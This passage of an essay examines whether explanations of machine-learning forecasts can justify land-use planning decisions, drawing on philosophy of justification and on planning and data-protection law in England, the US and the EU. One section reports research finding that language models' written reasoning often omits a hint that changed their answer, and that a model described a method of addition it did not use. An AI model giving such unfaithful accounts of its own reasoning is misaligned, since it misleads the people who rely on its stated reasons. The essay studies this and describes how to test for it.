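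Cause and effect can also run in both directions. Economic growth may lead to deforestation, which may in turn contribute to growth. Many of these methods rely on causal diagrams that do not allow such loops. For a city, this is a problem with almost every important feature, because new roads lead to more houses, which then lead to more roads.

Earth scientists sometimes combine machine learning with simulations of physical processes to make predictions for unprecedented conditions. According to Eigenbrod and colleagues, this is not yet possible for land use, because nobody has good enough simulations of the social and ecological processes behind it. Researchers also need detailed records from before and after a policy's introduction to estimate its effect. Few places have such records, and findings from one place often do not hold elsewhere.

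## Whether explaining a prediction justifies a decision

Suppose the city has settled the first four claims. Its analysts know what the model does, how well it predicts and where it stops being reliable, and a careful study has shown that a new road would bring 2,000 houses to the eastern fields. The council still has to decide whether to build the road. The fifth claim is that the outcome is worth choosing, given who gains and who loses, and people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about this claim.

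### Why someone acted and whether it was right

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Suppose a councillor's motivating reason for voting for the eastern growth area is that her brother owns land there and would profit. The area may still be a good choice because its soil is poor and a railway station is close by. Those facts are normative reasons for choosing it, whether or not she thought of them. Another councillor may vote for the same area in the sincere hope of lowering rents, but be wrong because building houses there would not lower them.

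*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) uses this distinction to criticise LIME and SHAP. It argues that people who ask for an explanation expect a motivating reason, which these methods don't provide. It adds that the methods don't provide a good normative reason either, because a technical approximation of a model does not reliably track moral considerations. Part of this argument is weak because it treats both methods as simpler approximations of the original model, which describes LIME better than SHAP. But the conclusion still holds for an exact SHAP value, because a function has no motives and the road's value of 0.225 in the toy field only describes a function's outputs.

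The explanation is not an official's reason for a decision either. Officials who designate the eastern fields have read a soil survey, a budget and several hundred objections as well as the forecast, and the SHAP values explain only how the field's features led to its score. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a decision, which allocates resources and so changes something, from a recommendation, which only suggests a decision. A growth forecast is not even a recommendation, since a planner can use the same high score as grounds for building on a field or for protecting it.

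Tajouri and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that aim to make it acceptable. In one of their examples, a bank uses a model to predict the risk of default. The SHAP values show that a low income and two recent defaults raised one applicant's predicted risk to 0.8, so the bank refuses the loan. They do not show why the bank chose its cutoff for refusing loans, or why a person with two defaults should be denied credit. Acceptance is an imperfect test of whether a decision is justified, because residents can accept a bad land-use plan or reject a good one.

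An argument for the road can include an attribution, but it depends on three other premises: that the road would bring houses, that the region needs those houses more than the fields, and that the council can defend the losses to the people who bear them. If the council has good evidence for all three, leaving out the attribution doesn't weaken the argument.

### The case for justification over explanation

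Some philosophers conclude that officials should stop trying to explain models and justify decisions instead. They start from the idea that a decision is right if it meets the standards that apply to it. For a transplant waiting list, these might include medical need, the chance of success and a rule that race must play no part. For a growth area, they might include housing need, soil quality, the cost of services and a fair division of losses.

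The next premise is that explaining how a model works does not show whether a decision meets these standards. Models often rely on features that are only correlated with what matters. For example, a growth model might use the number of planning applications in a district, when the council cares about how many families there need a home. The council could learn that applications drive the score without learning whether they are a good guide to need. An algorithm can also be easy to understand and still not deserve trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a transplant algorithm that is simple, open to inspection and sensible, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car.

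Babic and colleagues also argue that people can reasonably trust what they do not understand. Researchers still do not fully know how paracetamol relieves pain, but patients trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Similarly, an American appeals judge usually checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons, without trying to find out the trial judge's private motives. Babic and colleagues conclude that people subject to an automated decision need a justification, and that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

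The first two premises are hard to dispute. The comparison with paracetamol fits a long-term plan badly, because trials have measured the drug's effect on many patients, while nobody can run a trial of a region's next thirty years. A city can therefore rarely show that its forecast is reliable in the sense this argument requires. The sports-car example also supports the other side. Patients could object to the penalty because they could read the algorithm, and in a black-box model it might have gone unnoticed for years. Babic and colleagues accept that understanding a process can be enough to justify distrusting it, and still favour simple models for critical decisions where developers can build good ones.

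Their account also requires consistency over time. In one example, a hospital treats the sickest patients first during an influenza outbreak, finds that this favours one racial group, and switches to treating the poorest first. The final totals may look balanced, but the switch needs its own justification. A council can switch criteria in the same way without noticing. It might reject a western site because it is far from a station, then accept an eastern site that is just as far because its soil is poor. Each reason is reasonable, but the western landowner can fairly ask why distance mattered only in her case.

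### Justifying the whole system to the public

Most of these examples concern one person and one decision, whereas a land-use plan affects everyone in the region at once. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that governments should justify the whole system of data, algorithm, officials and outcomes, and that they owe this justification to the public. Pamuk lists five things that officials could justify, which for the city would raise these questions:

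| What officials might justify | Question about the growth plan |
|---|---|
| The decision in one case | Why is this field inside the growth area and the next one outside? |
| The algorithm or decision rule | Why does a score above 0.5 count towards designation? |
| The measure the system optimises | Why aim for the most houses, when the aim could be lower rents or less farmland lost? |
| The training | How did the analysts train the model for that aim, and how well does it do? |
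| The effects on society | Which groups gain from the plan, which lose, and does it widen existing inequalities? |

Counterfactual explanations and disclosures about a model mostly concern the individual case and the algorithm. Pamuk wants officials to focus on the model's aim, training and social effects, because citizens can judge these without following its calculations.

Pamuk also thinks the usual explanations shift power in ways their supporters overlook. A counterfactual explanation helps a person get what she wants, but whoever selects it gains influence over what she does. A farmer who reads that a sewer would have put her field in the growth area may pay for one without learning why sewers should count. Full disclosure gives power to the experts who can interpret it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania published much of the data and method behind a tool that scores children's risk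 of harm. An evaluation the county commissioned found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions, which staff had reduced only because they mistrusted the tool. According to Pamuk, county officials never justified the choices behind the tool in a public forum that could reach the families most affected.

This proposal suits land-use planning, where officials already present their plans to the public. It is weaker for long-term plans, because most of the results fall on people who don't hear the justification. Homeowners beside the eastern fields can come to a hearing and vote against the council, but the families who would live in the unbuilt houses mostly don't know that they would, and some of their members are not yet born. Pamuk accepts that officials may appeal to partisan values and leaves it to political debate to settle whether their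 reasons are good enough. In that debate, a plan that allows too few houses may win easily because the people it harms are absent.

### What defenders of explanation reply

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that even accurate models need explanation, because people make the final decision and often use accurate models badly. In one study that Buijsman cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time alone and 53.9 per cent with help from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another study, of 181 recruiters assessing job candidates, those with a system that was 85 per cent accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate.

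Good explanations might help people decide when to follow a model. Buijsman concedes that attributions and counterfactual explanations made little or no difference in most experiments, and suggests that they failed to give people real understanding. A few studies found that people made better decisions with explanations designed for a particular task. These results are a reason to look for better explanations, but they do not support the use of the SHAP tables that planners see now.

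Buijsman's other argument concerns correcting mistakes. A landowner may agree with the council on every fact about her field and still think it reasoned badly, but she cannot say where it went wrong unless she knows its reasoning. Buijsman holds that the final decision must be explainable, and people can meet that requirement even if an opaque model helped them earlier. In one medical example, a model suggests which tests would reduce uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results, so they can explain it without mentioning the model.

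In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli defends simplified explanations more directly. Suppose a council bans buildings above a certain height. Scans of the councillors' brains would show more of what happened in the vote, but a citizen learns more from two or three stated considerations, such as the council's wish to keep recreational areas and its belief that the ban is necessary to protect them. Zerilli argues that a short explanation of this kind is often enough for people to assess a decision if it also lets them predict how the decision-maker will behave in other cases. The same should hold for a machine that takes over a role held by a human.

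Zerilli claims only that such an explanation purports to justify a decision, and someone who knows the subject has to judge whether it does. SHAP values for a growth model often fail to meet even this standard. They are short, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that they cannot reliably show how the model's output would change if a feature changed, so they need not predict its behaviour. They also lack the kind of goal found in the council's statement, which combines a belief about tall buildings with the goal of protecting recreational areas. A citizen can object to either. A growth model has beliefs only in a loose sense, and its goal is to predict where builders will build. Zerilli grants that the goals of such systems are somewhat trivial. The goals that a citizen would want to dispute belong to the council, so analysing the model will not reveal them.

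*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* takes another route, starting from what a person wants to know after an unwelcome decision.

This 2023 paper argues that explanations are valuable to people because they can be evidence that a decision was fair. The evidence can be positive, showing that a change within the person's control would have led to a better result, or negative, showing that changing something irrelevant, such as the person's ethnic group, would have made no difference. Both kinds rest on the principle that officials may treat people differently only because of things that were plausibly under their control.

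That principle works for loans but not for land. A farmer cannot change her field's slope, soil or distance from the city, and a planner has good reason to treat fields differently because of them. Almost every zoning map would fail the positive test if it were taken literally. The negative test is more useful. Analysts can alter the income or ethnic make-up of a district in the data, run the model again and see whether the scores change. A difference gives the council something to investigate. Unchanged scores are only weak evidence of fairness, because the model may still be using location as a stand-in for income or ethnicity.

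### What the powerful owe the public

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* raises a more basic objection to the case for justification. People who hold power need good aims, proper procedures, and the authority to act. Citizens have reason to object to living under a wise and kind dictator, even one who makes excellent decisions. Showing that officials made a good decision addresses only their aims. Lazar argues that reasonably competent citizens must also be able to find out whether officials used their power properly, which requires an explanation of how they reached the decision. Officials owe this explanation mainly to the political community, and only partly to the individuals whom the decision affects.

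Australia's Robodebt system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. A lawsuit later revealed that it estimated their incomes by averaging, a rule the government should not have used. An official could have given a respectable justification for recovering overpaid benefits, but that justification would not have revealed the rule.

Lazar also replies to the comparison with medicine. Doctors can test a treatment in trials, and they usually want the same thing as their patients. When governments use models to exercise power, there may be no trial, no shared interest and no good reason for trust. A dispute over farmland can lack all three.

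The two sides differ over whether the way officials reached a decision matters if the decision is good. Lazar is more convincing on this point. If the eastern landowners paid the consultant who built the model, residents have a complaint even if the east is the best place to build. Babic and colleagues allow a similar exception, since they agree that an appeals court should care about evidence of a bribe. But a SHAP table would not show the payment. Lazar asks for explanations of who made each choice and with what authority, what evidence they used, and whether an equally good model would have given a different answer. A council could publish all of this without using feature attributions, which would leave out most of it even if they were perfect.

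### What no forecast can settle

A plan has to settle which outcomes count, how to share the losses and how much weight to give to people who will arrive later. A small example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose everyone accepts the following estimates of how two growth plans would affect three groups, in units of well-being:

| Group | Large eastern extension | Smaller western extension |
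|---|---|---|
| Present residents of the city | +10 | +5 |
| Households beside the new houses | −30 | −5 |
| People who move in later | +60 | +35 |
| Total | +40 | +35 |

The same forecasts can favour either plan, depending on how the council weighs losses and future residents. If every unit counts equally, the eastern plan wins. If the council counts each loss double, the western plan wins by 30 to 10. If future residents arrive after twenty years and the council discounts their gains by 3 per cent a year, those gains count for about 55 per cent of their full value, and the western plan wins by about 19 to 13. At 1 per cent a year, the eastern plan is narrowly ahead.

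The council cannot learn the right weights from the data. It can have ordinary reasons to discount future money, for example that people may be richer later and need it less. It is much harder to justify counting a family's well-being for less merely because the family will live in 2046. If the city does not build the houses, their future residents will live somewhere else, so their gain from the houses is the difference between the two homes. Someone also has to decide whether people who now live outside the region count at all.

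A survey would not settle these questions either. Babic and colleagues point out that a majority can be wrong about what is right, as majorities have been about slavery. And a survey about a growth plan could reach only current residents.

Analysts make some of these choices during the technical work behind a plan. When Huan and colleagues priced a hectare of grassland in Rotterdam nearly six times as high as a hectare of urban farming, they partly decided which outcomes count. Lazar argues that officials must disclose such judgements because they make them in the public's name.

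### A better average and a few places that pay for it

The Project Resilience study, which searched for land-use policies that absorb carbon, shows how an average can hide how losses are distributed. On average, one of its evolved policies absorbed more carbon than a simple rule and changed slightly less land, but it did better on both measures in only one of the 24,204 test cells.

Ten imaginary districts of equal size show how this can happen:

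| Districts | Simple rule | Concentrated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two districts | 20% of land changed, 14 tonnes absorbed | 80% of land changed, 80 tonnes absorbed |
| Eight districts | 20% of land changed, 14 tonnes absorbed | 5% of land changed, 2.5 tonnes absorbed |
| Average | 20% of land changed, 14 tonnes absorbed | 20% of land changed, 18 tonnes absorbed |

The concentrated policy absorbs more carbon than the rule for the same amount of land changed, but there is no district where it both absorbs more carbon and changes less land. In two districts it absorbs more carbon by changing four times as much land, and in the other eight it changes less land and absorbs less carbon.

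A farmer in one of the two districts might ask why most of the land around her must become forest. An analyst could reply that her district has the features for which the model predicts the most carbon absorption. That explains the policy and gives a reason for it, since absorbing more carbon is good for everyone, but it doesn't tell her why her district should give up its farms for a benefit that the whole world shares.

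The government could offer to pay her what the change costs her, show that any milder policy would harm poorer people more, or give her district a real say in the terms. The search could not have produced any of these answers, because it scored policies only on carbon and the amount of land changed, not on how they affected particular people. The government would also have to admit that the carbon figure for her district is among the least certain, because the predictor's test on past years contained few changes that large.

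The result of one cell in 24,204 does not prove that the policy is unfair. Beating the rule on both counts in the same place is a demanding standard, and a uniform rule can also be unfair, for instance by taking a fifth of the land from people who barely have enough. If the cells with large changes were almost empty, concentrating the changes there might be the fairest choice. Finding out would require data on who lives in those cells, which an average does not provide.

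### A formula that anyone could read

If explanation were enough to justify a decision, a formula that anyone can work out by hand should be easy to defend. In August 2020 the British government proposed such a formula for the number of homes that each council in England should plan for. It started from the higher of two figures, 0.5 per cent of the area's existing homes or the projected yearly growth in households. It then multiplied this baseline by

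1 + 0.25 × (*r* − 4)/4 + 0.25 × (*r* − *r*₁₀)

Here *r* is the ratio of the median house price to median local earnings, and *r*₁₀ is the same ratio ten years earlier.

Suppose a rural district has 60,000 homes, a baseline of 300 and a ratio that has risen from 9 to 12. Its multiplier is 2.25, so it must plan for 675 homes a year. A city with 200,000 homes, a baseline of 1,000 and a steady ratio of 6 has a multiplier of 1.125 and must plan for 1,125. Relative to its size, the rural district has to build twice as fast. Its council could explain its figure fully. It could also give an exact counterfactual, that the figure would have been 394 if the ratio had stayed at 9.

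Many councils and members of Parliament rejected the formula anyway. They objected that it assigned too many homes to rural and suburban areas, mostly in the south, and too few to northern cities that wanted to grow. Some called it a "mutant algorithm", Boris Johnson's phrase for the formula that had set school exam grades that summer. In December 2020 the government dropped the proposal, kept its older formula and added 35 per cent to the figures for England's twenty largest cities and towns.

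The objectors understood the calculation but disagreed with the government about what housing policy is for. The government reasoned that high prices are a sign of too few homes. Opponents replied that a formula based on prices would keep directing growth to places that were already prosperous. Some opponents may just not have wanted houses near them, so the proposal's defeat does not prove that the formula was unfair. In December 2024 a different government adopted another formula based on existing homes and affordability, with a higher baseline of 0.8 per cent. It was no easier to understand than the 2020 proposal, but ministers now had other priorities and a majority to support them.

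The exam formula had a similar fate. Pamuk notes that it did not use machine learning, had proper authorisation and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with past years. People understood the explanation but were still furious. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department left their posts.

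Openness helped in both cases because people could trace the results to particular choices and challenge those choices. With a black-box model, a rural council might have known only that its figure was high. A readable formula makes it easier to see which choices need justifying, but the government still has to justify them.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can produce something that looks much more like a justification than a SHAP table does. If a planner describes the eastern and western sites and asks which should go into the plan, the model will recommend one and write a page about housing need, soil and access to the railway. These are the right kind of reasons for a planning decision, but the planner still has to judge whether they are good ones and whether they influenced the recommendation.

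Even in arithmetic, a justification for an answer can differ from an explanation of how a model produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one, which justifies the answer but is not how the model found it.

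The mismatch does no harm in arithmetic, where anyone can check the proof. It matters more when the real influence is something a reader would object to. In another 2025 paper from Anthropic, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced it. Newer models may do better or worse, and these rates may not apply to planning documents.

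In a planning office, the hint might be a sentence in the request that reveals which site the council leader prefers. The model could recommend that site and write a page about soil and railways that never mentions the leader. A planner can test for this by deleting the sentence, or by listing the sites in the opposite order, and asking again several times. If the recommendation changes but the written reasons never mention the sentence or the order, they do not report what drove the output.

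The page may still contain a good argument. Poor soil is a reason to build on a field no matter who points it out, and a planner who checks the facts and weighs them can adopt the argument as her own. But she cannot treat the page's persuasiveness as evidence for the site, because the model could probably have written an equally persuasive page for the other site. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating justifications at all, because they think the facts a model learns from cannot determine which ethical principle should come first.

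Whether planners would do this checking is uncertain. Buijsman describes an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4, an earlier language model, on business problems for which it lacked some of the context. Their answers were 23 per cent worse than those of consultants who worked without it, and a short training session in using the model made the decline larger. In a different experiment, people who solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot relied on it less if it explained its answers. But the reader of a puzzle's explanation can check each step on the spot. A rationale for a growth area may depend on how many people will want to live there in 2050, which a planner cannot check at her desk.

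## What planning law asks of a decision's reasons

Most legal tests leave the council to judge whether a growth plan is the best one and whether its gains outweigh its losses. A court or planning inspector reviewing the plan instead checks whether the council has shown what the tests require, and an explained forecast can help with some of this.

### England: an appropriate strategy

Before an English council can adopt a local plan, an independent inspector examines whether the plan is "sound". The National Planning Policy Framework, the government's main statement of planning policy, lists the tests. In its December 2024 edition, one test is that the plan is "justified", which means "an appropriate strategy, taking into account the reasonable alternatives, and based on proportionate evidence". The 2012 edition required "the most appropriate strategy", but the government relaxed this in 2018.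 A council may therefore choose one site even if the inspector would have preferred another, as long as it considered both and has evidence for its choice.

This wording is changing. In December 2025 the housing ministry, MHCLG, consulted on a new draft of the *National Planning Policy Framework* (2025). The draft renamed the test "appropriate" and no longer mentioned evidence in it, though a separate policy still required evidence from "suitable and reliable sources". Some respondents wanted evidence back in the test. According to MHCLG's *Government response to the proposed reforms to the National Planning Policy Framework* (2026), the ministry restored wording that plans should be based on appropriate evidence. It also dropped a proposed duty to identify the "most appropriate" sites, partly because the duty would have been inconsistent with the soundness tests.

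*The August 2026 NPPF* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon, gives 17 August 2026 as the publication date of the final version. The old and new systems will run side by side for a while. The Planning Inspectorate's *Local plans* (2026) applies its new guidance only to plans that councils submit on or after 31 December 2026, so inspectors are still examining plans under the older arrangements.

Suppose the council's evidence includes the growth model's map and a SHAP chart that ranks road distance as the most influential input. An objector who saw the chart could ask whether the road data are out of date. To show that the forecast is reliable, the council would need the model's score on a later decade, alongside the null model's score. It would also have to compare the eastern and western fields on matters such as housing need, soil and the cost of sewers. A SHAP chart contains neither the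 scores nor the comparison of the fields, and a council could provide both without using a black-box model.

According to the Planning Inspectorate's *Procedural guide for Examinations and Gateways*, inspectors use all the evidence and their own professional judgement to decide whether it is reasonable to conclude that the plan is sound. They do not need proof that the forecast will come true. They can recommend adoption, adoption with changes, or withdrawal. The draft framework was even more lenient about the new regional strategies. If a strategy is meant to change the market, examiners should take a proportionate approach to its long-term assumptions, and the authority should monitor what happens after adoption. A strategy can therefore pass even if nobody has shown that its forecasts will hold under the plan.

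Anyone who wants the council to run the model again without the new road should ask early. Under the draft policy, councils should not prepare new evidence after they submit a plan unless the inspector requests it, and MHCLG kept that restriction. The new system includes an earlier check, gateway 2, at which an assessor advises on the plan and its evidence. The assessor has two weeks to prepare for a workshop of about two days, which focuses on up to five issues that the council chooses. The assessor can invite a technical specialist, but the Planning Inspectorate warns that the assessor will not have time to examine the whole plan in depth. A fault in a growth model could easily be missed if the council did not choose the model as one of the issues.

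### Declaring AI in planning evidence

England and Wales also have official guidance on AI in planning evidence, the Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*. It was first published in September 2024, according to the surveyors' magazine RICS Land Journal. People who deliberately use AI to draft text, produce "a summary or analysis" or alter images must declare it, briefly state what they used it for and what checks they made, and take responsibility for the result. If several experts contribute, each must make a separate declaration. Improper use may count as unreasonable behaviour, for which an inspector can award costs.

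A machine-learning forecast of growth would probably count as analysis under the guidance, although the examples given there concern drafting, summaries and images. The guidance does not require an explanation of how a model works. A council could comply by declaring that it had used a random forest to predict development, had tested the model on the years 2010 to 2020 and took responsibility for the forecast. The test would be the most useful part of that declaration for an inspector, and a SHAP chart would not replace it.

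The guidance requires a council that uses AI to summarise residents' objections to send the originals too, because the summary might leave out something the inspector has to consider. It has no similar rule requiring the council to supply the model along with a SHAP chart, even though the chart leaves out most of what the model does.

### The United States: rational zoning and reasoned agencies

American courts apply a much weaker test to most zoning. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), a company challenged a new ordinance that restricted much of its land near Cleveland to housing. It claimed that the land was worth $10,000 an acre for industry but only $2,500 for housing. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, ruling that where the case for a zoning classification is "fairly debatable", the legislature's judgement must prevail.

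Under the modern version, called rational-basis review, a challenger generally has to rule out every legitimate reason a legislature could have had. In *FCC v. Beach Communications*, a 1993 case about cable television, the Supreme Court accepted even "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A city defending its growth area under this test would not need a forecast or an explanation of one, and it would not have to show that the reason its lawyers give in court was the council's real reason.

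Courts do not accept every reason a city gives. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a Texas city could not require a special permit for a home for people with intellectual disabilities, because the city did not require one for similar buildings and the requirement appeared to rest on prejudice. Courts also apply stricter tests to racial discrimination, so a SHAP chart that ranked a district's ethnic make-up high could hurt a city's case by giving challengers something to investigate.

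State law can require much more. Oregon's statewide planning goals require "an adequate factual base" for land-use decisions, and reviewers look for evidence a reasonable person would rely on. An Oregon city that used the growth model to show how much land it needs would have to defend the forecast itself. The SHAP chart might help opponents find a weak input, but it would not show that the city needs the land.

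Federal agencies face another test when they approve a highway or plan the use of federal land. The Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply to city councils, lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Courts judge the agency on the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot supply new ones later.

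A dispute over a toll road near Charlotte shows how this test applies to forecasts. In *North Carolina Wildlife Federation v. North Carolina Department of Transportation* (2012), state and federal agencies had compared the region's growth with and without the road and found little difference. But their forecast of growth without the road assumed that the road existed, because one of its inputs was travel time to jobs, which planners had calculated on a network that included the road. The agencies had also told the public that the forecast did not assume the road. The federal appeals court ruled against them. They redid the study, and the same court upheld the new version in 2016.

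An explanation of the land-use forecast might have helped here. If a chart had shown that travel time mattered, a member of the public could have asked which roads the planners had included. But a plain list of inputs and assumptions would have prompted the same question, and the agencies would still have needed a proper forecast without the road. Such a challenge may be harder to win now, because in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the content of environmental reviews.

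### The European Union: comparing reasonable alternatives

The EU's 2001 directive on strategic environmental assessment applies to many land-use plans. Before adopting such a plan, an authority must publish a report that describes and evaluates the likely significant environmental effects of the plan and of reasonable alternatives. The report must also describe how the environment would probably develop without the plan. When the authority adopts the plan, it must state why it chose that plan over the alternatives. It must then monitor the plan's significant environmental effects.

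The growth model is best suited to describing what would happen without the plan, because that forecast assumes no new policy, although drift could still make the forecast wrong. To assess the eastern extension, the authority would have to estimate how the new road and houses would affect soil, water and wildlife, and make comparable estimates for the west. SHAP values for today's fields do not provide those estimates.

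The report must also describe how the authority carried out the assessment and any difficulties, such as technical deficiencies. A SHAP chart could help describe the model there. The report could also include facts that a council might be reluctant to publish, such as that most of the proposed growth areas lie outside the model's area of applicability, or that projections from different random seeds disagree.

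English regulations still require an assessment of alternatives, and MHCLG cites the legislation as a reason not to repeat the details in national policy. In *Heard v Broadland District Council* (2012), several councils had chosen a large growth area north-east of Norwich. The High Court found that their assessment had neither properly explained why they preferred it nor examined the alternatives in the same depth, and sent that part of the plan back. Explaining why a model gave the north-east a high score would not have fixed this, because the councils also had to explain why they had rejected the other places.

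### Rights to an explanation

The duties above concern plans, while newer European rules give individuals a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person subject to a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the uses in the Act's list of high-risk systems, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential public benefits, but the list does not include land-use planning.

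Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for the listed uses, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would leave Article 86's date unchanged but delay the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so how much effect the article would have in the meantime is debatable. Article 86 does not cover a growth plan under either timetable.

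The other right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In case C-203/22, which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

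The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

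A council could not escape this rule merely by having an official sign off a score. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others draw strongly on it. But the right still concerns decisions about individuals that rest on automated processing of their personal data:

| Decision | Right under Article 86 | Right to information about the logic under the GDPR |
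|---|---|---|
| A council draws a growth boundary after reading a forecast | No, because land-use planning is not on the list | Normally not, because no automated process decides about a person |
| Software refuses a planning application without human involvement | Probably not, for the same reason | Possibly, if it evaluates personal data about the applicant |
| Software scores households for housing assistance | Probably, because it concerns an essential public benefit | Yes, if the authority draws strongly on the scores |

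A landowner might argue that data about her field count as data about her. She would still have to show that the score largely determined a decision about her, even though the council also considered soil, services and objections. Tenants who might have lived on the field would have an even weaker claim. The AI Act does not apply to English councils, and the ruling in C-203/22 does not bind English courts because it came after the United Kingdom left the EU.

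### Could a post-hoc explanation satisfy these rights?

These rights rarely apply to land-use plans, but the dispute over how to satisfy them matters to planners because a council might voluntarily adopt the same kind of explanation. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) point out that the AI Act requires explanations but does not outlaw black boxes. They expect post-hoc tools to become the standard way to comply in many fields.

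The judgment in C-203/22 offers some support for this. Information about how different data would have changed the result is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed partly with the GDPR in mind. The Court also rejected a bare formula, so a company would not necessarily comply by replacing its neural network with an equation of a hundred terms. But the company must explain the principles it actually applied, and a counterfactual found by running the real model meets that condition better than a LIME formula that only approximates the model.

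Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) argue the opposite in *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They call post-hoc explanations "guestimates" and want governments to mark out "no-go" zones for them, especially where a decision has a high impact. They object that the explanations only approximate the model, change when the data change slightly, and split the credit for a prediction among correlated features until each looks unimportant. They accept such explanations for online advertising, but say they should be a last resort, if tolerated at all, in fields such as health care and law enforcement.

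This criticism is partly right. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagree with one another, which supports the worry about stability. But the word "guestimate" is too broad. A correct counterfactual is an exact statement about the model, and Witzel and colleagues rate exact Shapley values as technically sound in their own comparison of methods, unlike the SHAP estimates that most software produces.

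Their alternative is also weaker than they suggest. All three work for PolyML, a machine-learning company, so they may have a commercial interest. The paper promotes Fiins, a technique that selects a few important features, usually three to seven, before anyone builds the model. They argue that a model built from these features will be interpretable whatever algorithm it uses, but a short list of inputs does not show how the model combines them. Someone who knew that the toy growth model used only roads and sewers would still not know that having both adds an extra 0.2. If a neural network replaced the formula, the combination could be very hard to follow even with only five inputs.

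Günther and colleagues, who have no such product to promote, reach a similar conclusion. They prove that people learn little about complex models from common explanations, and so find it hard to imagine that today's local post-hoc explanations would be appropriate under Article 86, though explanations with the added guarantees they propose might be.

The text of Article 86 requires less information about the model than this reading suggests, though the reading is a reasonable account of what legislators wanted. It calls for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank could explain much of this without SHAP values by stating who saw the score, how much weight it had and what else they considered. Courts may later require more, but the proof cannot establish how much information about the model the law requires.

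Buszydlik and colleagues have a different reason to doubt post-hoc explanations, and it also applies to interpretable models. They studied a black-box model that Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for checks on whether they were still entitled to benefits. In 2019 it triggered 22 per cent of the city's fraud investigations, although it never officially left the pilot stage. The city stopped using it in 2021, and journalists later found that it had performed poorly and selected people from vulnerable groups more often than expected.

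The researchers identified five types of hazard in the system of model, officials and rules, and considered how explanations could have helped with each, even on the most optimistic assumptions. Explanations could reasonably have addressed only a small fraction of the hazards, and several major ones would have remained even with an interpretable model. The training data were probably part of the problem. The city had collected them from cases its own experts had picked for investigation, so some groups may have been overrepresented from the start.

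Planning records can have the same fault, as when a growth model gives good soil a low score because the region has long protected it. A readable formula might show the low score more clearly than a SHAP chart, but an inspector would still need the history of refused applications to know that builders had wanted the land.

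## Which uses are defensible, and what gives stronger grounds

How much evidence a use needs depends mainly on how soon someone would notice a mistake and how hard it would be to undo. A SHAP chart may therefore be a good reason to spend an afternoon checking the road map, even when it cannot justify a growth boundary.

Amarasinghe and colleagues classify the uses of explanations in public policy by who reads them. Developers use them to look for faults in a model, senior officials to decide whether to adopt it, and frontline staff to decide whether and how to act on a prediction. People affected by a decision use them to contest it or to try to get a better one next time. The researchers had in mind early-warning systems, in which a model picks out the people or buildings most at risk and staff with limited time work through the list. In 2020 they found no well-designed trial with real users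 showing that explanations improve results for any of these uses.

Early-warning systems lead to many small decisions, and staff soon learn how some of them turned out. A growth plan is one large decision whose results arrive decades later, so the list needs some changes for planning:

| Use in planning | Which of the five claims it needs | Usual way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in data and models | The explanation describes the model correctly, at least roughly | Analysts take an unremarkable chart as proof of a sound model |
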